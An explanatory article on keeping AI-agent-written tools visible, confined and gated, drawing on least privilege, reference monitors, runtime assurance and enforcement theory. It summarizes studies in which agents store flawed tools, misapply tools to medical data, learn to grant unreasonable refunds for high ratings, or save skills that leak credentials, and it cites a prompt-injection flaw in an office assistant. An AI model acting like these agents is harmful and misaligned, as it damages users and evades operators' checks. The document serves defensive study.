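# Designing AI-made tools that can be monitored, bounded and kept within safe limits

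## Tools written by AI agents, and three requirements on them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a program, known as a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. People used to supply nearly all of these tools, but agents now write small ones for themselves, and many systems store them for reuse. Agent-made tools can move money, change files and send messages, often before any person has read their code. A design principle for them has three requirements. People should be able to see what a tool does, the tool should have access only to what its job needs, and a check should run alongside it to keep it out of states where it would do harm.

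A language model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding software, called a harness, runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a simple loop of alternating model calls and tool calls, and stresses how differently the two behave. A function that fetches the weather in New York runs the same way every time, but a model that a user asks about taking an umbrella may call that function, answer from general knowledge or ask which city the user means. The distinction is less clear for a tool written by an agent, because a model with unpredictable output wrote the code, even if the code runs consistently once saved.

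Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, put the difference between supplied and agent-made tools into a formula. CUAWright is a harness in which every action the agent takes is a terminal command. At step t the programs open to the agent are

P_t = P_env ∪ P_agent(w_t)

where P_env holds the programs that came with the environment, w_t is the agent's own folder at that step, and P_agent(w_t) holds the executable files the agent has put there. Someone can review P_env before the agent starts. P_agent grows while the agent works, so a review at the start covers none of it.

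A skill is a stored bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a kind of task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes skills, which describe a procedure, from tools, which provide an implementation that the agent can call. Skills and tools are often packaged together. In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026), for example, a library consists of a set of tools and one skill file that explains in ordinary language when and how to use them.

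### From a gap to a stored tool

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent and has given it a tool for looking up orders and access to the payment service. Dozens of customers want refunds for damaged goods. For each refund, the agent has to make several calls to find the order, check the price, work out the amount and send the payment, because no single tool does all of this.

The agent writes a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, rejects any amount above $200, and otherwise instructs the payment service to pay. The shop also has a rule that refunds must never total more than $10,000 in a day, but the tool's code does not include it. That daily maximum is a hard limit, meaning that exceeding it counts as harm.

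Next the agent tests the tool on an order or two, reads the output, corrects a mistake and runs the tool again. Lu and colleagues describe the same sequence of writing, running, inspecting and revising in their harness. Such a test shows that the tool does the job, but nothing in the sequence requires the agent to check whether the tool could also do damage.

The agent then stores the tool for reuse. Alita, an agent system from 2025, wraps the tools it has made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. This gives them the same kind of interface as tools supplied by a software company. When another customer complains a week later, the agent searches its library, finds the refund tool by its description and calls it in a single step. The purpose of making the tool is to avoid working out the procedure again, but the agent now relies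 on a description it wrote in other circumstances.

Systems differ in what starts the cycle. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates those that build a tool when the existing ones fail, as the shop's agent did, from those that explore and build tools before any request. Systems also differ in how long their tools last. Live-SWE-agent, which repairs software, mostly reuses its tools in later steps of the same repair. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own parameters, context, toolset or structure based on its experience to do better in future, and requires the change to persist. Persistence matters for safety as well as performance, because a flawed script kept in a library can do damage every time an agent chooses it based on its description, rather than only during the task it was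 written for.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and calls the growth of a tool library an irreversible ratchet, because a dangerous tool stays in the library if it proves useful. "Irreversible" seems too strong, since an operator can prune the library or, as in the data-lake system, freeze it after a training phase and examine a fixed set of tools. But pruning by usefulness would keep any dangerous tool that is useful.

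*CacheRouter* (2026) traces the idea of agents making their own tools to Voyager, an agent that built a library of skills and used it in later tasks, and to Tool Maker, a 2023 system in which language models generated, validated and reused tools. The best figures on current practice come from Lu and colleagues, who ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 long desktop tasks. The agent saved at least one program file in 89 of the tasks and wrote 776 such files in total. It ran 192 of them in two or more separate commands, and the rest, about three quarters, were throwaway scripts. These figures establish that a capable agent with a terminal routinely writes tools, but not that agents left alone build lasting libraries, because the reuse counted was all within a single task.

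It is harder to tell how much the tools help. When the researchers told the agent not to use commands to write or change files, its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. But the ban also covered ordinary file editing, so stopping the agent only from making tools could have lowered the score much less.

### Why one requirement does not replace another

For the refund tool, visibility means that the shop can find out which version of the tool ran, with what arguments, and what it paid. Boundedness means that the tool can reach only the order records and the payment service. The third requirement is that the tool stays out of the unsafe region, the set of states or sequences of actions beyond a hard limit. Here, that region contains every state in which the day's refunds total more than $10,000. Meeting any one of these requirements thoroughly does not make the others unnecessary.

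In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated a service agent that kept a memory of past cases, and they tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until round 60, then deteriorated sharply. From the logs, the researchers found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and learned to link refunds with high ratings. Ten queries is a small sample, and the flaw lay in the agent's memory, not in a tool. Still, the case shows that logs can be good enough to find the cause of a failure without preventing it. A monitor, a component that reads such logs and reports violations, would have revealed the problem sooner, but it would not have blocked a payment unless someone had given it the power to do so.

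Visibility also requires more than a list of tool names. *Autogenesis* (2026), which proposes a protocol for managing changes to an agent's parts, notes that a tool can keep its MCP interface while its implementation changes. If the shop's agent rewrites its refund tool on Tuesday and the log records only the tool's name, Monday's and Wednesday's payments will look the same in the log even though different code made them.

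Confinement, the second requirement, fails in another way. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that built a tool to find personal data in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and telephone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could be used to re-identify the patients. A sandbox, which isolates running code and enforces limits on what it can reach, would have let the same output through because the tool didn't need unauthorized access to any file to produce it.

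Attackers can also exploit access that a tool is permitted to have. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired. An outsider could send a specially written e-mail, and the assistant could treat its text as an instruction and expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An office assistant has to read e-mail and company documents, so removing those permissions would have eliminated the flaw but also stopped the assistant from doing its job.

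The refund tool is another example of this gap. Fifty refunds of $200 bring the day's total to exactly $10,000, which is the hard limit. Another $200 refund would exceed it, but that refund uses the same service and the same permission as the first fifty, so a list of what the tool may access can't be used to block it while allowing the others.

So the shop needs a gate, a runtime check that can allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect. A gate on the daily total would stop the fifty-first payment, but only if its count is right and every payment passes through it. The first condition requires a reliable record. The second requires confinement, because an agent that still holds the password to the payment service can write another tool that pays directly, and the gate will never count those payments.

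In one test by Shao and colleagues, an agent first gets a harmless request to unpack an archive into a given folder, and may write a tool to do it. The agent is then asked to unpack another archive into the current folder, and this archive may contain a file whose stored path leads out of the folder to the system's password file. The second request names a permitted destination, so a gate that examined only the arguments of the call would let it pass. Across the 25 cases of this kind, the eight models tested behaved unsafely about two-thirds of the time. A sandbox that allows writing in only one folder would stop the stray file whatever the arguments were. A gate on every file write would also stop it, but that gate would then be confining the tool, as a sandbox does.

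### Where the principle comes from

This combination of requirements joins ideas from computer security and control engineering that are decades older than language models. It has no evident founding text and should not be credited to one author.

The second requirement comes from the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One, as the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces it, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Another, complete mediation, is that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The paper's glossary defines confinement more narrowly than is usual today, as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot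 release the data. An agent-made tool is much like a borrowed program, since the operator responsible for it did not write it. But its needs become known only when the agent writes it, so an administrator cannot decide them in advance, as they could before installing a borrowed program. The easy course is to let the tool inherit all the agent's privileges.

The reference monitor is a design for the check. It goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson considered the main threat to be a malicious user who writes and runs programs to seize control of the operating system. Anderson reported that existing controls were meant to contain accidents and errors, and that adding protection afterwards was unlikely to make a system secure. The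 remedy was a single component that stands between programs and data and decides whether to allow each access. It must satisfy three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Despite its name, a reference monitor acts as a gate, because it can refuse access.

In the shop, these conditions mean that every payment has to go through the gate, whichever tool makes it. The agent must not be able to edit the gate or its running total, so neither can be kept in a folder where the agent writes its own programs. The gate should be a few lines of code that add two amounts and compare the result with a limit. A second language model might judge unusual cases better, but nobody could verify it in the sense that Anderson's successors meant.

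A classical reference monitor decides whether a given program may have a given kind of access to a given object. Checking the daily total is different because the answer depends on what has already happened. The third idea, runtime assurance, helps here. Control engineers use it when they want to fly an aircraft or run a plant with a controller too complicated to prove safe. They let that controller run but keep a simpler, trusted one beside it (the Simplex architecture is the best-known form). A switching component monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simpler controller while there is still room to recover. In software, the equivalent of the simpler controller is a fallback. When the gate refuses a refund, for example, the request might go into a queue for an employee.

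The borrowed approach is harder to apply to some tools. An engineer has equations that predict where an aircraft will be in two seconds. The refund tool is nearly as easy to predict, because a payment changes the total by a known amount. For a tool that sends e-mail or edits a company's web pages, it is much less clear what the state is, let alone how far it is from a harmful one.

Current surveys list the parts separately. Qi and colleagues give least-privilege permissions and sandboxes as one component of an agent system, runtime safeguards with a way to undo actions as another, and audit logs as a third. Actual systems may have fewer of these components. Lu and colleagues ran their desktop tasks inside a virtual machine, but for web tasks they kept the agent's folder on the host computer and ran its commands in the ordinary system shell, with a time limit on each command. They leave sandboxing,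 validation and automatic rollback to future work.

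## What goes wrong when agents write and reuse tools

An agent-made tool can do harm because its code is faulty, or because the agent uses sound code for the wrong job. Shao and colleagues measured both in September 2025, in the experiment with the archive requests described above. Agents behaved unsafely in 131 of the 200 runs, and the two causes accounted for nearly equal shares.

### Twenty-five pairs of tasks

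Each of the 25 cases targets a different type of vulnerability from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code from language models is secure as well as correct. As with the archives, the agent first gets a harmless task, for which it may write and store a tool, and then a security-sensitive task, in which it may call that tool.

The agent follows Alita's design. It makes a plan, then carries it out in Python, with access to a list of its stored tools. In the prompt, Shao and colleagues encouraged tool-making by promising a reward for creating helpful tools, and also promised $1,000,000 for solving the task. They told the agent to verify arguments before calling a tool, but gave it no instruction about security. The results therefore describe agents that were encouraged to make tools without being told to make them safe.

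Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each run using the user's request, the agent's plan and steps, and examples of vulnerable code for that case. It classified the agent's work on the second task as secure or insecure and, if insecure, attributed the fault to either the stored tool or how the agent used it.

| Model | Unsafe runs | Flawed tool | Sound tool used unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
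| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

Shao and colleagues give a rate of over 76% in their introduction, but the highest value for any model in their results is 76%. The judge could also blame both the tool and its use, but the two causes add up to the total for every model, so no run is counted under both.

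### Faults in the code

The archive tool shows how a flaw can survive the agent's own testing. The tool uses a standard Python function that writes every file wherever its stored path leads. Suppose the user wants the files extracted to the folder /work, and the archive contains an entry named ../etc/passwd, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". That path leads from /work up to the top of the file system and down into /etc, so the function overwrites the system's password file if the agent's account has permission.

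Ordinary archives contain no such entries, so the tool works in the first task. A safe version would work out each file's destination and refuse any file that would fall outside the chosen folder. Someone who knew about this weakness could find it by reading the tool, without knowing what the agent would later unpack.

In another case, the agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The function tests only whether the address ends with the domain's name, so it accepts malicious_example.com as part of example.com. Here too, the agent stored the function with the mistake already in it, then reused it to decide which addresses to trust and which to redirect.

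### Sound tools in the wrong place

The tool for removing personal data is harder to fault. The user had said that every customer table in the company had columns for names and telephone numbers, plus business data. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, wrote a fixed list into its tool, which was a reasonable solution for those tables.

When the medical records came, the user mentioned a tight deadline, suggested using the company's existing data processing capabilities, and planned to give the result to a commercial team. The agent's plan included a step to validate the result, but the agent approved the data for release with postal codes, ages and hospital departments left in.

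A reviewer examining this tool when the agent saved it would have had little reason to reject it. The problem arose only when the agent applied the tool to different data, so checks have to cover the call as well as the code.

A reused tool can also do more than the new task requires. In one case, a user asked the agent to make a test folder identical to a development folder, and the agent wrote a tool that copies files from a source folder to a destination folder and deletes anything in the destination that isn't in the source. When the user later wanted to replace one database settings file in the live system, the agent chose the same tool. The source folder held only the new file, so the tool would have deleted every other configuration file in the live folder.

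The medical and folder cases are two of five that Shao and colleagues wrote separately to show more realistic risks. They are not counted in the 65.5%, and they show how such failures happen but not how often. In the main experiment, a typical failure in tool use was a missing security check between the agent's steps.

A perfect review of new tools would have addressed the 69 unsafe runs in which the tool itself was flawed, but the tools in the other 62 unsafe runs would have passed. Shao and colleagues therefore propose scanning each tool before storing it and having a model reassess its safety at each reuse, though they did not test this proposal.

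### How much weight the figures can bear

Each model was tested on only 25 cases, and the best and worst models differ by five cases, or 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 14 unsafe runs out of 25, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 73%, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The cases also cover 25 chosen vulnerabilities, most of which may never come up in ordinary office tasks, so the 65.5% rate doesn't estimate how often agent-made tools fail in daily use.

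The judge seems fairly reliable. Human safety experts assessed all 25 cases for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-235B, and their agreement with it was 0.72 and 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the judge was looking for vulnerable code, so an unsafe verdict doesn't mean any damage occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own runs, which had the lowest unsafe rate and were not covered by the human check.

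A more serious weakness is that Shao and colleagues report no runs in which the agent faced the second task without a stored tool. Language models often write insecure code from scratch, so an agent that had never seen the first archive might have made the same mistake with the second. The experiment shows that agents store flawed tools and call them again in risky situations, but it can't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

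### Newer models

Shao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar test on 11 newer models. Several researchers worked on both the original experiment and the report's February edition (version 1.5), so the newer test is not an independent replication.

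The test again has 25 cases, each with a harmless round and then a sensitive one. After the first round, the system stores the agent's tool. In the second, it scores how close the new task is in meaning to each stored tool's description and offers the agent the three closest matches. The agent then decides whether to use one. Because this search finds tools for similar-sounding jobs, it could offer a function written for customer records when the task concerns medical ones.

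Liu and colleagues compute the unsafe rate as

R = (1/25) Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if, in case i, the agent reuses a stored tool and produces an unsafe outcome, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge here too. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 24%, and Gemini 3 Pro the highest, 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at 40% and Grok 4 at 48%. The average over all 11 models is about 43%.

The fall from 65.5% to 43% may not be progress, because the two experiments count different things. If an agent ignores its library and writes new, insecure code in the second round, Shao and colleagues can count the run as unsafe, but it scores zero under the formula. This difference in counting could explain some or all of the fall.

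The same definition makes the baseline uninformative. Liu and colleagues report that the rate was 0 for every model before the agents built up any tools. An agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one, so the formula would give 0 however insecure its code was. The useful comparison between agents with and without a library on the same sensitive tasks is still missing.

Liu and colleagues also tried warning the agent that tools it had made, reused or downloaded might be unsafe, and told it to put security first when creating, choosing and running them. The warning lowered the rate for many models, but they call the remaining risk non-negligible in some settings. Developers have since released more capable models than any in either test, and better coding ability may well reduce flaws like the one in the archive tool. It is less clear that better coding would help in the medical records case,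 where the code did what the agent had written it to do.

### When a bad lesson outlasts the task

A later experiment, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does compare agents with and without a library, but it concerns skills and starts from malicious tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer works with a code repository. The user wants the hook to send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and writes a hook that sends out the local settings.

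To test for this, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence contains nine malicious tasks and nine related but harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers erased everything except the skill library, so any lasting change in behaviour had to come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of an agent program and a method for learning skills.

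Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it then caused harm. Agents that did the same tasks without learning skills caused almost no harm. One learning method, SkillOpt, produced unsafe skills on all four agent programs but led to no harm in the new session on any of them. On one of those programs, the agent never retrieved the unsafe skills. An unsafe skill does nothing until an agent retrieves and follows it, so an operator has further chances to intervene after it is stored.

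The malicious tasks account for most of the harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Agents can still write flawed tools during harmless tasks, as Shao and colleagues found. Mao and colleagues counted harmful acts that agents completed in tasks containing no attack, so their test could miss flaws that cause harm only on certain inputs. The archive tool, for example, would look safe because nobody would give it a malicious archive.

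The 1.5% figure also needs some caution. In a closer study of two combinations, harm averaged 16.0% with no malicious exposure and 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the low overall figure. Every agent program ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers also selected attack patterns that reliably left an unsafe skill behind or turned a later task harmful, so their rates show that harm can carry over but don't measure how common this is.

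### Matching each failure to a safeguard

Besides flawed code and unsafe use, harm can build up over many permitted calls, as with the fifty-first $200 refund, or arise from what several tools do together. The experiment by Shao and colleagues could not reveal cumulative harm, because each case ends after one sensitive task, and it was not designed to reveal harm from combined tools. Mao and colleagues come closer to testing combinations in nine of their sequences, where the agent learns a chain of steps that collects data, processes it and sends it out. Later tasks need only part of that chain, but the agent may run all of it. A shop could face the same danger with two tools that are harmless alone, one that reads customer records and one that sends e-mail, because together they can leak the records.

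The table gives the main safeguard for each of these failures, although several would often work together. A new or changed tool must pass an admission check before agents may call it. A tool's permission manifest declares which files, networks, credentials and other tools it may use, and a sandbox can then enforce those limits. The safe envelope is the set of states and actions in which the tool may operate, with a margin between it and the hard limit.

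| Failure | Example | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | The archive tool trusts the paths stored in the archive | Check before first use: an admission check looks for the flaw; a sandbox limits the damage if the check misses it |
| Wrong context | The agent uses a tool for customer records on medical records | Check each action: a gate compares the new data and purpose with the conditions for which the tool is valid |
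| Excess permission | A tool can delete a whole live folder when the job is to replace one file | Confine the tool: a permission manifest and a sandbox allow access only to that file |
| Cumulative effect | One more $200 refund takes the day's total above $10,000 | Define the envelope: set a limit on the total; a gate then keeps the count and refuses the payment |
| Combination of harmless tools | One tool reads customer records and another e-mails them to an outsider | Make actions visible across tools: a shared record follows the data, and a gate uses it to block the e-mail |

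## Defining the safe envelope

The shop knew its hard limit on refunds because someone had already set a daily maximum of $10,000. Most harms a tool can cause have no such figure. Before a gate can prevent a harm, people have to name it, work out which actions could cause it, and define a condition that a program can check using data it can read. Then they set a margin so that the tool stops short of the hard limit.

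### From harms to rules a program can check

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through most of these steps for a calendar agent. It starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use on aircraft and self-driving vehicles to look for harm in how the parts of a system interact.

In one example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent e-mails colleagues and tells them the reason. Nobody attacks the agent, and all three tools work correctly.

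Analysts first identify the people the calendar agent affects, in this case the user and the other meeting attendees. They write down what each group values and define a loss for each value. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and late notice is a loss because the other attendees value prompt news of changes. The analysts then work out how the agent could cause each loss and decide which losses are serious enough to address. This leads to two requirements. The agent's notification e-mails must contain only the essential details of the event, with nothing private unless the user has authorized it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

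A program can't check either requirement because "private" and "promptly" have no definite meaning in the data. Doshi and colleagues therefore replace them with narrower specifications. All details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, information derived from private information carries the same restriction or a stricter one, and no e-mail may contain anything private from its recipient. The agent must also send one e-mail to every attendee directly after each change to an event. A program can read an attendee list, so it can check who may see what. However, the rule also treats harmless details as private, such as the title of a public lecture, whenever the recipient isn't on the list.

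Each resulting rule forbids a flow of data or a sequence of calls, requires it, allows it automatically, or allows it only after the user confirms. These rules can be more or less strict. The strictest one in the example forbids any e-mail once the agent has listed the events. It would have kept the appointment secret, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so it could then hardly notify anyone. A looser rule might allow e-mails that follow an approved template, or require confirmation only when the recipient works outside the company.

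Doshi and colleagues modelled this agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set bound for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside e-mail. With the rules, it found none, and useful sequences remained, such as creating an event, moving it and e-mailing the participants. The result holds only within the bound and for a model in which data already carry the right labels, and the demonstration did not include a language model.

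Doshi and colleagues have only proposed a way to get those labels in real systems. Tool descriptions in MCP carry a few optional hints. The proposal would make at least three labels compulsory, stating what the tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether anyone has verified its output. Doshi and colleagues also plan a policy engine outside the agent that would intercept each call and check it against the rules.

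Both ideas are harder to apply to tools that the agent makes itself. Doshi and colleagues choose a narrow agent with a known set of tools because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. They expect a company to trust the labels on its in-house tools and to seek certification for others. A tool that the agent has just written is in-house only in a formal sense, and if the agent also writes the labels, they are no more reliable than the code. The set of tools also changes as the agent writes new ones. The shop can handle these changes by attaching each rule to an effect, such as a payment or an outgoing e-mail, rather than to a tool's name. If the agent then writes another refund tool, the rule covers it from its first call, provided that the tool can pay only through the gate.

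For the shop, the analysis might produce rules like these:

| Harm | How calls could cause it | Rule on data the gate can read | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds exceed $10,000 in a day | Many permitted refunds add up | The day's recorded total must not exceed a set figure | Room for payments not yet on record |
| A customer gets the same refund twice | The tool tries again when the payment service doesn't answer | One refund per item on the order | An unanswered payment counts as paid |
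| Money goes to a stranger | The tool takes an account number from the customer's message | The destination must match the account that paid for the order | None |
| Customer data reach an outsider | A second tool e-mails what the refund tool has read | No order data may go to an address that isn't on the order | Unlabelled data count as private |

The table omits an obvious harm, which is that a customer may lie about the damage. The gate can read the order but can't inspect the vase. The shop could require a photograph, which a program can check for. But that rule would only catch missing photographs, so a customer who sent a picture of someone else's broken vase would still get the money.

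### Room to recover

A system can obey every rule even when it is too late to prevent a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it satisfies a rule against collisions, but no driver or controller can prevent the crash.

Control engineers therefore distinguish two regions, which *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) defines. The safe region contains the states that satisfy the system's operating constraints and exclude outcomes such as collisions. The recovery region is the smaller part of it from which a trusted backup controller can always keep the system within the safe region. The car near the wall is in the safe region but has left the recovery region. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger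 region the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set, so "safe" means different things in the two papers.) The hard limit is the edge of the safe region. The envelope has to fit inside the recovery region, and the backup controller takes over at that region's boundary.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 went into a dive. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The boundary of the safe envelope mattered because the system had to act while there was still enough height for the manoeuvre.

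For a robot moving towards an obstacle, the boundary is a matter of simple mechanics. The distance it needs is

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which it slows down. The first term is the distance it covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m. The envelope therefore ends 1.2 m before the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues derive the second term for a vehicle that can slow down by one unit of speed per unit of time, and find that its speed must not exceed √(2d).

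The boundary depends on the robot's speed. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.35 m to stop, and at 3 m/s it needs 2.55 m, so a fixed line at 1.2 m would stop a slow robot too early and a fast one too late. The delay also has to include the time between checks. If a gate checked the robot's position only once a second, a robot travelling at 2 m/s could cover another 2 m before the next check.

All of this assumes that the robot brakes at the rate used in the formula. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.2 m to stop. A robot that starts to react 1.2 m from the obstacle will then hit it at about 1.4 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. They recommend calculating with a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to stay safe throughout that range.

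In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce a drawback of planning for the worst case. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. They divide its possible states (its distance from the path and the direction it faces) into small cells. For each cell, they compute bounds on every motion that could follow once the backup controller takes over. They include a cell in the safe region only if the robot stays within the 1 m limit throughout and reaches a core region near the path, where a separate proof shows that it will remain stable.

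Which cells survive depends on how the path bends. The regions for a left-hand bend and an equally sharp right-hand bend overlap considerably but differ. A region valid for every bend contains only the cells shared by all of their regions, and if it is too small, the backup controller takes over unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues therefore compute a region for each range of curvature in advance. While the robot is moving, their method combines only the regions for the bends it may meet before it could recover. This allows a larger envelope without weakening the limit, but it requires enough information about the path ahead.

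For most agent-made tools, it is useful to define the safe envelope by what people could still undo. Nobody can recall an e-mail once the recipient has read it, so the envelope has to exclude sending e-mail. People can restore a deleted file if an intact copy exists, so the folder-copying tool that Shao and colleagues describe would be far less dangerous under a rule that allows deletion only after a fresh backup. Making an action reversible can enlarge the envelope, and it is often easier than predicting exactly what a tool will do.

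### A margin for missing records

A refund total stops growing once the gate refuses new payments and those already under way have gone through. The gate needs a margin here because its information may be out of date. If the payment service takes a few seconds to report each payment and the agent makes several calls at once, the recorded total will lag behind the true one.

Say that up to five $200 calls, counting the one the gate is checking, may be missing from the recorded total. If the gate allows the call, the true total could be $1,000 higher than the record. The gate may therefore allow calls only while the recorded total is at most

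$10,000 − 5 × $200 = $9,000.

In the worst case, the record shows $9,000 but is missing four payments, and the gate allows a fifth, which brings the day's refunds to exactly $10,000.

The same rule is too strict on a quiet day. If every payment has already reached the record, the gate will allow a refund when the recorded total is $9,000 and refuse the next one at $9,200. The shop could have paid four more without exceeding its maximum, but those customers have to wait for an employee.

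The figure of five is an assumption that the shop has to enforce. It could limit how many calls run at once, but that isn't enough if finished payments can also be missing from the record. If the payment service stopped sending reports for a minute, ten payments might be missing, and the $1,000 margin would no longer cover them. So the gate also has to check how old the record is and refuse calls when it is too old.

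As with the robot's path, better information allows a smaller margin. If it is known that only two earlier payments are missing from the total, the gate needs to leave room for three calls, or $600. It needs no such margin if it counts every outstanding payment, which it can do by reserving the money. Before passing on a call, the gate adds the amount to its own total, in a single step that no other call can interrupt, and refuses the call if the new total would exceed $10,000. The total now includes each payment before the money moves, so the shop can pay all fifty refunds.

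A smaller problem with reservation is that the outcome of a payment isn't always known immediately. The gate should release the money when a payment fails, but if the payment service doesn't answer, the payment may have gone through. To be safe, the gate should keep the amount reserved until the outcome is known. This may block a refund the shop could have afforded, but it can't take the shop over its limit.

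### Which rules a gate can enforce

The shop's rules all forbid something, so a gate can enforce them by refusing actions. The calendar agent also had a rule requiring it to send notices after each change, and a gate cannot make an agent send an e-mail by refusing actions. The theory of enforcement defines this difference precisely.

A rule divides all possible histories, meaning sequences of actions that may go on forever, into permitted and forbidden ones. It is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite history. In other words, there is a point at which the agent has broken the rule and nothing it does later can repair the breach. If P is the set of permitted histories, the definition reads:

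for every history x outside P, there is a number n such that x₁x₂…xₙy is outside P for every continuation y.

The term "safety property" describes the form of a rule and has little to do with how much protection the rule gives. The daily maximum is a safety property because once the shop has paid $10,200 in one day, no later action can undo the breach. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property because any finite history can still continue in a way that satisfies it. A payment that is unconfirmed today might still be confirmed tomorrow.

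Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps taken so far. It can't allow a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, even if a later step could put things right, because the program might end first. If it rejects a sequence, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

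Schneider applied the result to common security rules. Rules about who may access what are safety properties. A guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not, but it becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Restrictions on information flow aren't safety properties either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been had the secret been different, and a single run can't show that.

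A mechanism of this kind can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file, much like the calendar rule against sending e-mails after listing events. Both rules also block messages that would have revealed nothing. The $9,000 threshold is likewise stricter than the shop's actual rule, so it guarantees compliance with that rule but also blocks a few harmless refunds. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a rule that permits no execution at all.

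His theorem applies to mechanisms that can only stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) studies a more powerful mechanism, the edit automaton. According to the abstract of *Edit automata*, a journal article on the same model, it can end the program, suppress an action while letting the program continue, or insert an action of its own. Ligatti and colleagues judge enforcement by whether it is sound, meaning that everything that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a program that already obeys the rule runs with its meaning unchanged.

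By this standard, edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. To enforce the rule about confirmation, the automaton holds back each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payment.

### When an action cannot be taken back

An agent's gate may not have that freedom. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines a gate that has to decide on each action before it takes irreversible effect. The gate knows everything that has taken effect so far. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results on enforceability are mathematical, with no supporting experiments. But it builds on the older theory, and a reader can follow its main argument without special tools.

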